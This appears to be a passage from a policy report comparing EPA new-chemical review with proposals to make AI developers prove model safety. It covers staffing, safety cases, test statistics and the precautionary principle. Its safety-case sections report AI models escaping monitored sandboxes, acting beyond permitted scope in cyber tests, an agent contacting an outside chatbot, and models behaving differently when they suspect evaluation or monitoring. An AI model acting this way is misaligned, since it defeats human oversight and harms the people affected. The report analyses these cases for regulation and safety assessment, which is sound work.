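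A representative of one environmental group told GAO that the EPA could work faster if companies sent complete information at the start, and that speed is the wrong measure of success because Congress wanted thorough reviews. Engler disputes that complete information would speed up reviews, saying that even notices with many toxicity studies sit in the queue.

The groups also object that the EPA lets companies sell new chemicals before testing them. *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals* (Bergeson, 2026) describes a suit that the Sierra Club and CHIPS Communities United filed in the Ninth Circuit in August over the EPA's approval of two chemicals for making semiconductors. According to Earthjustice, the environmental law organization that announced the suit, the agency had identified possible cancer, neurological harm and "even sudden death", and admitted that it lacked the information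 to calculate the risks. The EPA's orders let the companies start production but require them to stop after a set time unless they have submitted certain test results.

Such an order is reasonable only if the temporary limits are strict enough to protect workers from a danger nobody has measured. The Act requires the EPA to restrict such a chemical as much as necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk, but when the size of the risk is unknown, it is hard to show that any limit short of a ban is enough. The court's decision could affect how much the EPA can use conditional approvals.

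In early 2026, House and Senate Republicans circulated drafts that would renew the EPA's power to charge fees and change other parts of the law. Democrats responded coolly to both, and by June nobody had introduced either. Engler's coalition wants Congress to tell the EPA to ignore hypothetical uses, assume that companies obey other laws, and leave everyday hazards such as skin irritation to those laws. A separate bill by Senator Pete Ricketts, the Sound Science Act, would give the EPA more duties when it evaluates existing chemicals, promote consistency with workplace rules, and expand court review.

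None of this is likely to pass soon. After the November elections, Aidala (2026) wrote in *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* that Congress might still renew the fees before the end of the year but would probably not make more substantive changes. Democrats take control of both houses in January.

### Too few reviewers, or the wrong rules?

The EPA attributes its delays to a lack of staff. In fiscal year 2022, its chemicals office had the equivalent of 305 full-time employees and said it needed 374. The shortage was worst among specialists. In June 2022, the division that reviews new chemicals had two human health assessors, the scientists who judge whether a chemical could harm people. Companies sent about 500 notices and exemption requests that year, or roughly 250 for each assessor. Contractors drafted some of the assessments, but the EPA's own assessors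 were still critical to finishing a review.

More money would have solved only some of the chemicals office's problems. Congress let the office hire up to 25 scientists outside the normal civil-service rules from fiscal year 2022, but it hired none in the first year because it was still completing the paperwork. New recruits needed long training before they could review chemicals alone. GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) found that the division did not follow most of the key practices for managing a federal programme, and that its draft strategic plan did not identify the resources needed to meet its goals.

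Engler argues that resources are not the problem, because the number of determinations did not change much after the EPA's budget rose in fiscal year 2023. Engler's table lists 96 determinations in 2022, 101 in 2023, 144 in 2024 and 89 in 2025. The extra money may have contributed to the 2024 rise once new staff had learned the job, but a single year is weak evidence.

### How many reviewers would an AI regulator need?

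Suppose a law requires a finding on every new frontier model within 30 days, and developers file 40 models a year, including substantially changed versions. Each review takes 400 person-days to test the model, check the developer's evidence and write a finding that can withstand a court challenge. After leave, training and meetings, each reviewer has 200 days a year for casework. All these numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

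Forty reviews at 400 days each come to 16,000 person-days, so the regulator needs 80 reviewers. If a third of developers send late information and the regulator has to redo half of the work on their models, it needs about 93.

That is enough for an average month, but developers often release competing models within weeks of each other. If eight filings arrive in the same 30 days, reviewing them will take 3,200 person-days. Each reviewer can work about 16 days in that time, so meeting every deadline would take about 200 reviewers, many of whom would have little to do in a quiet month.

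Even a small shortage of reviewers would also create a backlog over time. With 70 reviewers and no rework, the regulator would complete 35 reviews a year, and the queue would grow by five models a year to 20 after four years, or about seven months of work. An AI model may be out of date after such a wait, even though a chemical can still be worth selling.

A regulator can have a worse shortage of specialists than of reviewers overall. If 40 of the 400 days for each review have to come from an expert on biological weapons, the regulator needs eight such experts. If it has only two, it can complete ten reviews a year, no matter how many other people it employs. The EPA had this problem with its two health assessors.

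Staffing at today's AI bodies is hard to compare with these figures. The European Commission said its AI Office had more than 125 people in 2025, but that included staff working on other things, such as research policy and support for businesses. If a third of them could review models, the office would have had about 40 reviewers, half the number needed for an average month in this example. CAISI was smaller than the AI Office then. Both may have grown since, and AI tools could reduce the work in each review, though people would still have to check the results and defend them.

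Neither body has to issue a finding on every model, so each can concentrate on the models that worry it most. A legal duty like the one Congress gave the EPA would remove that freedom. Until 2016, a shortage of EPA reviewers left people exposed to chemicals nobody had properly examined, whereas since then it has mostly delayed companies. If legislators made AI developers wait for a finding, the developers would have a strong interest in a well-staffed regulator, which could help the regulator get funding.

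The chemical industry now lobbies for the EPA to have adequate funds, but without much success. The reform allowed fees to cover up to 25% of the programme's costs. The EPA's first fee rule, in 2018, brought in only about 13% of an estimate of those costs that the agency called "artificially low". The power to charge fees was due to expire on September 30, 2026, but Congress extended it that month in a stopgap spending law, as Bergeson (2026) reports in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*. The administration's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would cut about 61 full-time positions from the EPA's work under the Act, but the agency would still have to make all the same findings.

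## Can a developer show that a model is safe?

EPA scientists have to write the finding on each new chemical, often with very little information. A law could instead require the company to argue that its product is safe and have officials judge the argument. Companies in nuclear power and aviation already write such arguments, called safety cases, and AI developers have begun to produce something similar. Developers can support a safety case fairly well when a model is too weak to do serious harm. This is much harder for a powerful model, because the argument then depends on safeguards and on predictions of how the model will behave.

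### The parts of a safety case

A safety case has a claim, an argument, evidence and stated conditions. For example, a company that wants to release a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software on customers' computers, might claim that the agent will destroy a customer's data without permission in fewer than one task in a million. The argument would be that the agent seldom tries to do this and that a monitor, a second AI model that checks the agent's actions, blocks most attempts. The evidence would be test results for both models, with an account of how the company obtained them. The conditions might be that the monitor is always on and that the company does not train the agent further.

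Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketch a safety case that allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and tools and a set amount of extra training. Once improvements or training exceed these limits, the developer has to write a new case. Regulators could use such limits to decide when a changed model needs another review.

Developers already publish system cards, which report results, and safety frameworks, which describe procedures. A safety case must explain why those results and procedures are enough. If a developer says its model is below the danger threshold in its framework, it must also justify that threshold. Buhl and colleagues say the reader should assume the system is unsafe until the argument is convincing, which puts the burden of persuasion on the developer. This burden matters legally only if the reader has the power to refuse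 approval.

Safety cases spread through several industries after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics objected that companies could follow fixed design rules without thinking hard about what might go wrong. Critics of safety cases say that a weak one is easy to write, hard to review and falsely reassuring. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, although most practitioners consider them effective.

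### Arguing that the model lacks the ability

The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it could not cause a given harm even if someone wanted it to. Experts decide which abilities would be dangerous, and testers try to get the model to demonstrate them. The testers need good tools, plenty of attempts and a version of the model without safeguards. Otherwise, a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks those abilities. If the tests are good, nobody has to predict what users will ask for or whether a filter will work.

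As models improve, developers find it harder to argue that they are incapable of serious harm. In July 2026, OpenAI could say that GPT-5.6 was below the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its own framework. By September, OpenAI had announced in *Path to Astra* that a newer model, Astra, had reached that level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore has to base its case for releasing Astra on something other than an inability to carry out serious cyberattacks.

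Tests can also become too easy. When a model gets nearly everything right, the test shows only the minimum level of its ability. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that this has happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether its models could automate AI research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has built harder tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models now complete some tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, and that the models' abilities are getting harder to measure.

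### Arguing that safeguards will prevent harm

A developer can admit that its model is dangerous but argue that safeguards will prevent harm. Filters can block dangerous requests, monitors can stop harmful actions, and a sandbox (a closed computing environment) can limit what the model reaches. The developer needs evidence that each safeguard works against determined opponents and was always on.

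A developer can fail the second requirement without noticing. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic had an eleven-month gap in the filters it relied on to catch dangerous requests and did not notice it at first. The company had to revise its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risks. A safety case written during those months would have described a safeguard that was partly missing.

It is also hard to measure how well a monitor works, because before release there are no real attacks to test it on, so developers make up examples. The UK AI Security Institute's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers had generated the attacks.

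For the coding agent, whether the company's claim is close to true depends on where in that range the monitor's miss rate falls. If the agent tries to destroy data in one task in 1,000 and the monitor misses 0.2% of the attempts, the customer loses data in two tasks per million. If the monitor misses 23%, the customer loses data in 230 tasks per million. Even the better result falls short of the company's claim, and the company could have honestly published either one.

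Monitors may also be getting less reliable as the models they watch improve. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes tests in which AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped undetected in roughly 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

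Some monitors read the reasoning a model writes down as it works, which helps only if the model needs to write it down. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could, without writing any steps, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best result was on problems that would take about six minutes.

Finally, a monitor has to lead to action in time. On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. OpenAI has since built a system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

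### Arguing that the model will not behave harmfully

The third argument is that the model won't do harm, even though it could and perhaps nothing would stop it. Developers call a model aligned if it acts as they and its users intend. To argue that a model is aligned, they test what it does when it has a chance to misbehave, study how they trained it and look at its record in use.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how much this argument requires. Its section on misaligned models makes eight main claims and uses all three lines of argument. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit many of the possible harms. But it rates the harm from any unnoticed pervasive misalignment as only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

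Anthropic supports its judgment that such misalignment is "very unlikely" with four weaker claims that it is only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". One draws on experience with earlier models and another on tests of the current ones. Weak reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent, as when two witnesses who have never met describe the same car. But if the models were good at hiding their behaviour, tests of both the current models and their predecessors could be misleading. Because these reasons partly overlap, a reviewer should give them less weight than their number suggests.

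Testers also sometimes see the misbehaviour they are looking for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity exercise, affecting real people and organizations. Newer models have behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the newer models are more aware that they are being evaluated. If greater awareness is the reason, the better scores would not show that the models were safer.

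### What 3,000 clean tests can show

All three arguments use test results, but even results with no failures can only put an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. With a higher failure rate, a set of *n* tests would show no failures less than one time in 20.

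The bound is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ equals 0.05. Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

After 3,000 clean tests, the bound is therefore one failure in 1,000 uses. If people use the model a billion times, the tests can't rule out a million failures, though the true number may be zero. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer of the coding agent would need three million tests without a failure. A single failure in those three million would raise the bound to about 1.6 in a million.

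Testing alone cannot practically show that the risk of a rare catastrophe is low enough. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a chance of one in ten million or more per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. By the same formula, a developer would need 30 million years of operation without such an event to show that the risk is below that threshold. Engineers in other industries handle this problem by estimating how often each part fails and combining the estimates. This works for parts such as pumps, whose failures they understand, but nobody yet has a comparable account of why AI models misbehave.

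The 3/*n* bound also assumes that each test is drawn independently and at random from the model's uses after release. The table shows what we can conclude from the same 3,000 clean results when that assumption is false.

| What is true of the tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures it allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and typical of real use | 0.1% | 1 million |
| Typical, except that 1% of real uses resemble nothing in the tests | 1.1% | 11 million |
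| The model suspects a test in 96% of them, never suspects one in real use, and may behave differently when it does not | 2.5% | 25 million |
| Only 30 different situations, each repeated 100 times with the same result | About 10% | About 95 million |

In the second row, the developer knows nothing about 1% of uses, so the model might fail in all of them. This gap weakens the bound elevenfold, and more tests of the kind already run would hardly help.

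People who want a model to fail make the problem worse because they look for requests that will get past its safeguards. If one attempt in 1,000 gets past a safeguard, an attacker who automates 1,000 varied attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one success. For deliberate misuse, the useful measure is the time and skill an attack takes, rather than the failure rate on average requests.

Even when a developer has real failures to count, the failure rate depends on which records it chooses to count them against. Anthropic searched its records after Claude models got into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests accidentally connected to the internet. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), a first search of about 141,000 records from tests with possible internet access found three incidents, or one in 47,000. That search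 missed a set of records containing a fourth. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious, which makes the rate about one in 120 million. But only 9.2 million of those records showed even possible signs of internet access. Most of the others probably gave the model no chance to break into anything, so the lower rate is not good evidence of what a model does when it has the chance.

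### When the model may know it is in a test

Unlike a solvent, an AI model may behave better in testing than in use. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, 96% of the results in the third row of the table provide no information about its behaviour at other times. Only 120 of the 3,000 clean tests would count, and 3/120 is 2.5%.

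That calculation is a worst case, because a model can suspect it is being tested and still act as it otherwise would. But 凤凰网 reports that AISI also found models sometimes changing their behaviour depending on whether anyone was monitoring them, so a developer can't assume that suspicion makes no difference. A model may also suspect a test without revealing it, in which case even the remaining 4% of results are doubtful.

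The most important question is whether the model can tell tests from real use. If it suspected a test in 96% of ordinary conversations too, its good behaviour in tests would be a fair guide to its behaviour with customers, at least until it learned to tell the difference. A developer relying on behavioural tests should therefore report how often the model suspects a test in both settings. The developer can also make the tests more realistic. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI replays records of its employees' coding sessions to see how a new model would act in them.

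### METR agreed, but not because of the safeguards

Anthropic has had outsiders review its arguments since October 2025, when *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as "very low, but not fully negligible". The August 2026 report raised the rating to "low" for the company's models as of July.

METR staff reviewed that rating in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They placed much less weight on the safeguards or on the training meant to make the models behave. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect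 a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

So METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of the argument from inability, which gets weaker as models become more capable. Its agreement about the July models should therefore not reassure anyone about their successors. The review was also modest, since it was based only on Anthropic's internal report.

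METR had reached a similar verdict in the spring on a different danger, that a model might automate research and development. METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about its own use of the model. METR criticized the survey's small sample and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the original report. It agreed partly because of its own tests and partly because nobody had reported the model automating a key field of research since its release.

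A regulator deciding before release would not have had that last piece of evidence. It might have had to hold back a model that turned out to pose little risk because the developer had argued badly. That would have been a loss, but the developer could have reduced it by running a better survey.

### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI began to adopt safety cases after the July break-in at Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants would be hard. In November, the company introduced safety cases along with a review each time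 a model moves from research to staff use, and from staff use to public release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

The timing is better than in most laws, which apply when a model reaches customers. OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible for the July break-in, so a safety case due only at release would not have covered it.

OpenAI's safety cases also rely on different arguments at different stages. 日本時事新聞 explains that during research, the company relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Once employees or customers use the model, isolation is no longer practical, so the company has to rely more on alignment. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

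OpenAI's own default is to hold a model back until the evidence is good enough. But OpenAI writes the case that the model is safe, sets the standard of proof and judges whether the case meets it, under the supervision of a committee of its parent foundation's board. Outside testers examine the most capable models before public release, but OpenAI decides whether to release them.

### Safe, safe enough or careful

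A law that asks a developer to "show that the model is safe" could mean three different things.

A law requiring developers to show that a model is safe would, if read literally, require proof that the model will never cause serious harm. No test can prove that for an AI model or a drug. A court would probably interpret the law less strictly, but legislators should specify the standard they intend so that the court doesn't have to guess.

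A second possibility is to ask the developer to show that the risk is below a stated level. The law would have to specify the harm, the highest acceptable rate, the uses covered and how confident the developer must be. This is already possible for failures that are common enough to measure. For example, a law could require a developer to show with 95% confidence that its coding agent destroys data without permission in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks, using tests that the regulator chooses from real customers' work. The developer would need about 30,000 tests without a failure, which it can get by running many copies of the agent at once.

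Such a number would be little more than an expert's guess if the risk were a model escaping human control. Ajeya Cotra of METR writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful models might try to undermine control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that companies' claims about this risk are too imprecise for anyone to verify, and that training may only have taught models to do well on the tests. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, agree that alignment is unsolved and report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. A regulator could still accept an argument that a model is too weak to escape control, but could not responsibly accept a claim that a very capable model has less than a one-in-a-million chance of escaping.

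The third possibility is to require reasonable care, meaning that the developer ran the tests and took the precautions that a competent company would. A law can require this of every frontier developer today, because a court can judge conduct from records and expert witnesses without knowing the true risk. But a careful company can still release a dangerous model, especially when nobody knows how to make it safe. If all the leading companies use the same poor test, each can point to the others as evidence that it acted reasonably. A court can find a whole industry careless, but it usually does so after the harm has occurred.

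Legislators could therefore require developers to take reasonable care generally and to meet a stated level of risk for the failures they can count. For the gravest dangers, legislators could also require a safety case now, if they accept that officials will have to judge an argument rather than check a number. People disagree about whether that would amount to a ban on the most capable models. Cotra would start with the burden of production, because she thinks the field needs far more evidence before anyone can verify safety claims or set standards.

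### Who should check the evidence?

Anthropic's arrangement with METR shows that an outside review depends heavily on the terms of access. For the October review, Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, though it did neither. That month, it gave six METR employees nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team had, and it no longer held a veto over their published risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

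Better access led to a different problem, because outsiders have to take much of what METR found on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and reveal that passages were missing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from the same project, agrees that the risk from the July models was low but says they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

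Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. The article cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. It also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. The last objection is the strongest. METR has repeatedly criticized Anthropic's evidence in public, so it is willing to disagree, but it cannot delay a release or require Anthropic to keep working with it.

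Developers could pay for safety evaluations without controlling them. Chemical companies pay fees towards the EPA's reviews, but they cannot choose the reviewer or dismiss one whose findings they dislike. An AI law could similarly require developers to pay into a fund and have a public body such as CAISI assign the evaluators. The evaluators would report to that body, and the developer could not veto the report or hide evidence from officials. The published version could omit trade secrets, as published chemical reviews do. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to test models before release and support independent assessments.

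Assigning the same evaluator to several companies would also make their claims easier to compare. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes its pilot of this approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, although the companies took part by choice.

Many of the people who can judge a frontier model have worked at an AI company or have friends at one. If strict independence rules excluded them all, the remaining evaluators might lack the skill to find the flaws in a safety case. It would be better to let them advise but have them disclose their ties and publish as much of the evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge their work. Officials with no financial stake in the answer should decide whether to accept the case, and they should be able to read the parts the public can't.

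## What speaks for and against making the developer prove safety?

No developer can yet show convincingly that a very capable model is safe, so a law that required this would keep some models off the market, including some that would have done no harm. Environmental lawyers have argued for decades about whether similar losses are justified under the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against serious dangers before the science is settled.

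The weak version of the precautionary principle lets a government act despite uncertainty but doesn't shift the burden of proof. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defends the strong version, which shifts the burden to the product's maker. If a product poses a serious threat, the government presumes that it should restrict the product unless the maker produces evidence that persuades officials otherwise. Sachs, a law professor, was writing about chemicals, five years before Congress amended the 1976 Act.

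### The developer knows most and earns the profit

A developer has the model, its training records and the people who built it, so it can run a test in an afternoon that an outsider might spend weeks negotiating to run. It also decides how much anyone will learn about the model. Sachs uses fellow legal scholar Wendy Wagner's phrase "strategic ignorance" to describe chemical makers' habit of not studying their own products. Requiring evidence of safety before a company can sell a product gives the company a reason to study it.

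The argument from profit is that a company expecting to earn money from a risky product should pay to measure the risk, rather than leave that cost to taxpayers or the people who might be hurt.

The best reply is that a developer also knows which tests will make its model look good, which is a reason for someone else to choose the tests, though the developer can still pay for them. More basically, neither argument settles who should lose when honest tests are inconclusive, because the developer may then know no more about the danger than the agency does.

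### Harm that falls on other people and can't be undone

Sachs would leave risks that people accept voluntarily, such as skydiving, to private agreements and the courts. But people killed in an epidemic that an AI model helped to start would not have agreed to that risk. Sachs adds that a regulator can mistakenly clear a dangerous product or block a harmless one, and that the 1976 Act guarded mainly against the second mistake. Sachs would rather risk blocking a harmless product when bystanders would bear the harm from a dangerous one.

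Who bears the burden of persuasion matters when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose that releasing a model would bring $1 billion in benefits, and that one kind of misuse would do $100 billion of damage. Release is worthwhile if the chance of that misuse is below 1%. Tests can only narrow the chance to between 0.1% and 10%. Nobody can then show whether it is above or below 1%, so the model is released if the government bears the burden and withheld if the developer does.

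The risk of irreversible harm strengthens the case for waiting. A developer can still release a delayed model if it proves harmless, after the public has lost some months of use, but nobody can recall a dangerous model's weights once they are published. This argument assumes that officials will learn something during the delay and that the delay itself won't cause irreversible harm.

### What the proposals for AI would require

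*Taking control* (2023) would prohibit development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer presents "affirmative evidence of safety". It contrasts this with companies' own safety frameworks, which let development continue until tests reveal a danger. *Affirmative safety* (2024) would have regulators set the acceptable level of each risk and require developers to show that they stay below it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives regulators and developers the same roles, and suggests that developers might then release models in phases and compete over whose safety case is best. Such competition is possible, but it depends on customers being able to tell a good safety case from a bad one.

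The most detailed design, proposed in *Certified Safe* (2024), borrows from how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. A developer planning a very large training run first applies for permission to train. The application includes details of the model, a forecast of its abilities, a timetable and proof of security measures. While the model trains, the regulator lists the requirements for release and the developer plans an experiment for each one. The developer then runs the experiments, and the regulator checks the results. If the model passes, the regulator issues a card stating how the developer may deploy it and which precautions must continue.

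A fixed list of requirements is a much lighter burden for the developer than a duty to prove "safety", because the developer knows in advance what it has to show. But somebody has to write the list, and *Certified Safe* counts this among its main unsolved problems, along with designing reliable experiments and keeping the overhead from slowing American innovation.

In the United States, a developer might also argue that a model is a form of speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) replies that an approval scheme would contain enough procedural safeguards even if the First Amendment protects language models. That conclusion may be too strong, because in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that the censor must prove a film is unprotected. If courts treated models like films, Congress might be unable to put the burden of persuasion on developers.

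### Would the duty amount to a ban?

Critics of these proposals say that nobody can prove a model safe, so a duty to prove it is a ban, and its supporters should call it one. They also expect that officials unwilling to impose a ban would settle for something worse. An agency might accept thousands of pages of paperwork that prove little and that only a company with a large compliance department could produce. Or it might require proof only of something narrow, such as that the model never prints a racial slur, which has nothing to do with catastrophe.

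Sachs calls the demand for zero risk a straw man, because legislators choose what the maker has to show, which could be "no substantial risk" or benefits greater than the risks. *Safety Cases* (2024) points out that six industries in Britain already justify their safety with structured arguments, though none of them could prove that an accident will never happen.

This answers the critics for products that engineers understand, but the critics are largely right about the effect for the most capable models. Even *Taking control* concedes that AI experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety", so its prohibition would last until somebody found out how. A supporter can openly defend that as a pause with a condition for ending it, but can't also say the rule would be a small burden.

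Some people who share the worry about AI prefer a "burden of evidence", which would require the developer to report how hard it looked for dangers and what it found. In this report's terms, that is a burden of production, and it would not ban anything.

### People also die waiting

Sunstein, a legal scholar who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, is the best-known critic of strong precaution. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he objects that the strong version is "literally paralyzing". Every choice carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a principle that forbids risky choices forbids all of them. As Sachs reports, one of Sunstein's examples is drug approval. Long trials protect patients from dangerous drugs but also delay life-saving drugs for patients who need them now. Requiring proof of safety for AI might similarly hold back a model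 that would have helped hospitals find the flaws in their computer systems before attackers did.

Sachs answers that legislators face such choices constantly and aren't paralysed by them. Every American state bars people from practising medicine until they prove they are qualified. This limits the supply of doctors, and the US government counted 65 million people living in areas short of health professionals, but hardly anyone thinks untrained people should be allowed to operate. Lawmakers can also write exceptions. The treaty that banned the insecticide DDT lets countries register to keep using it against malarial mosquitoes, and the FDA has faster routes for urgently needed drugs.

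Sunstein and Sachs are partly arguing about different things. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* describes a strong version of the precautionary principle that is not limited to serious or irreversible threats, whereas Sachs would apply the principle only to serious ones. Sunstein is right that the principle gives a legislature no way to decide which dangers it should cover. But the same objection applies to a law that leaves the burden of proof on the government, which also creates risks and requires a default.

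Sunstein would have regulators compare costs and benefits, which requires numbers. Carpenter identifies them with a model from insurance, in which the expected harm is the expected number of accidents multiplied by their average cost. If a million people take a drug that destroys the liver of one patient in 100,000, and each case costs $2 million, the expected harm is $20 million. Nobody has reliable figures for how often an AI model would take over a power grid or how much that would cost. Sachs would leave it to the developer to do the calculation and persuade officials to accept it. This wouldn't improve the numbers, but poor numbers would count against the developer.

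### What happened to drugs and chemicals

A famous test of the claim that such rules kill innovation comes from American drug regulation. Before 1962, companies could sell a new drug unless the FDA objected in time. Congress then required them to get FDA approval first and to prove that a drug worked, as well as that it was safe. In a study published in 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman used data from before 1962 to estimate that companies would have introduced about 40 new drugs a year without the change. The actual number fell to about 16.

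Peltzman's method counts the effects of everything else that changed in the same years as effects of the law. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tried to correct for this by comparing the United States with Britain, which did not yet require proof that drugs worked. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If American productivity would have fallen as much as Britain's without the law, then the law halved it rather than cutting it to a sixth. Britain had begun its own safety reviews by then, so the law's effect may have been larger.

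Either way, the cost was substantial. The American drug industry still became, in Sachs's words, "the most innovative and profitable" in the world under these rules. Its success shows that an industry can survive approval requirements, but not how many useful drugs never appeared.

The evidence on chemicals is weaker but helps to separate the two burdens. Sachs cites estimates that testing under the European Union's REACH law would cost €3–13 billion over eleven years. Even the top estimate comes to about 0.2% a year of the €537 billion European chemicals market. But this is a forecast averaged across the whole market, and tests that add little to the cost of a best-selling solvent can make one with few buyers unprofitable.

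The American reform of 2016 did the opposite of REACH, moving the burden of persuasion without requiring a basic set of tests. Filings then fell sharply, and companies' advisers say their clients prefer to launch in Europe. New fees explain part of the fall, but the pattern suggests that companies would rather pay a predictable amount for tests than wait an unpredictable time for a decision.

### Large companies, friendly officials and rivals abroad

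A safety case that costs $20 million would take 2% of a $1 billion research budget but 20% of a $100 million one. Sachs accepts that gatekeeping can be anticompetitive. *Certified Safe* notes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly supported approval rules. Their support would make sense if the rules hurt smaller rivals more, but also if they were worried about safety. The best reply to this objection is to exempt small companies, few of which could afford to train a frontier model anyway.

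The economist George Stigler argued that industries capture their regulators. Companies care a lot about a rule that governs them, most citizens barely notice it, and officials may depend on the companies for expertise and future jobs. *Certified Safe* cites American airlines' record of only two deaths since 2010 as a success for the FAA, which also certifies aircraft. That figure excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people. The FAA had approved that plane after letting Boeing employees do much of the certification work.

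But a captured agency is a danger under either rule. If the agency has the burden of persuasion, it can do nothing and the product stays on sale. A veto also lets officials favour one company over another or extract unrelated concessions. Published reasons and a right of appeal would limit this, but the federal review of GPT-5.6 offered the public neither.

Work might also move abroad. Carpenter finds the reverse of a race to the bottom in drug regulation, where Europe long had looser rules than the United States but tightened them until many observers considered it the stricter of the two. A drug company can't escape the FDA by moving its laboratory, because the rules apply to anyone who sells to Americans. The same is true of a company that sells access to a model, but much less true of one that releases its weights publicly, because anyone can download them from a country with no such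 rule. Carpenter expects countries with looser rules to attract AI laboratories, so people in a country with a strict law could still use models that local companies aren't allowed to sell.

### Are models the wrong thing to regulate?

Approval also works only if the regulator knows that a product exists. Drug regulators get help from insurers, which won't pay for unapproved treatments, and from doctors, who need a licence to prescribe. Carpenter finds no comparable network around AI, although regulators may be able to detect a developer from the computing power and electricity that a frontier model uses. A failed drug also does no harm if nobody takes it, while an unreleased model can be stolen or used inside the company. Carpenter does not rule out approval, but suggests that governments could start with registration and reporting and learn from them, much as American drug law grew in stages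 from 1906.

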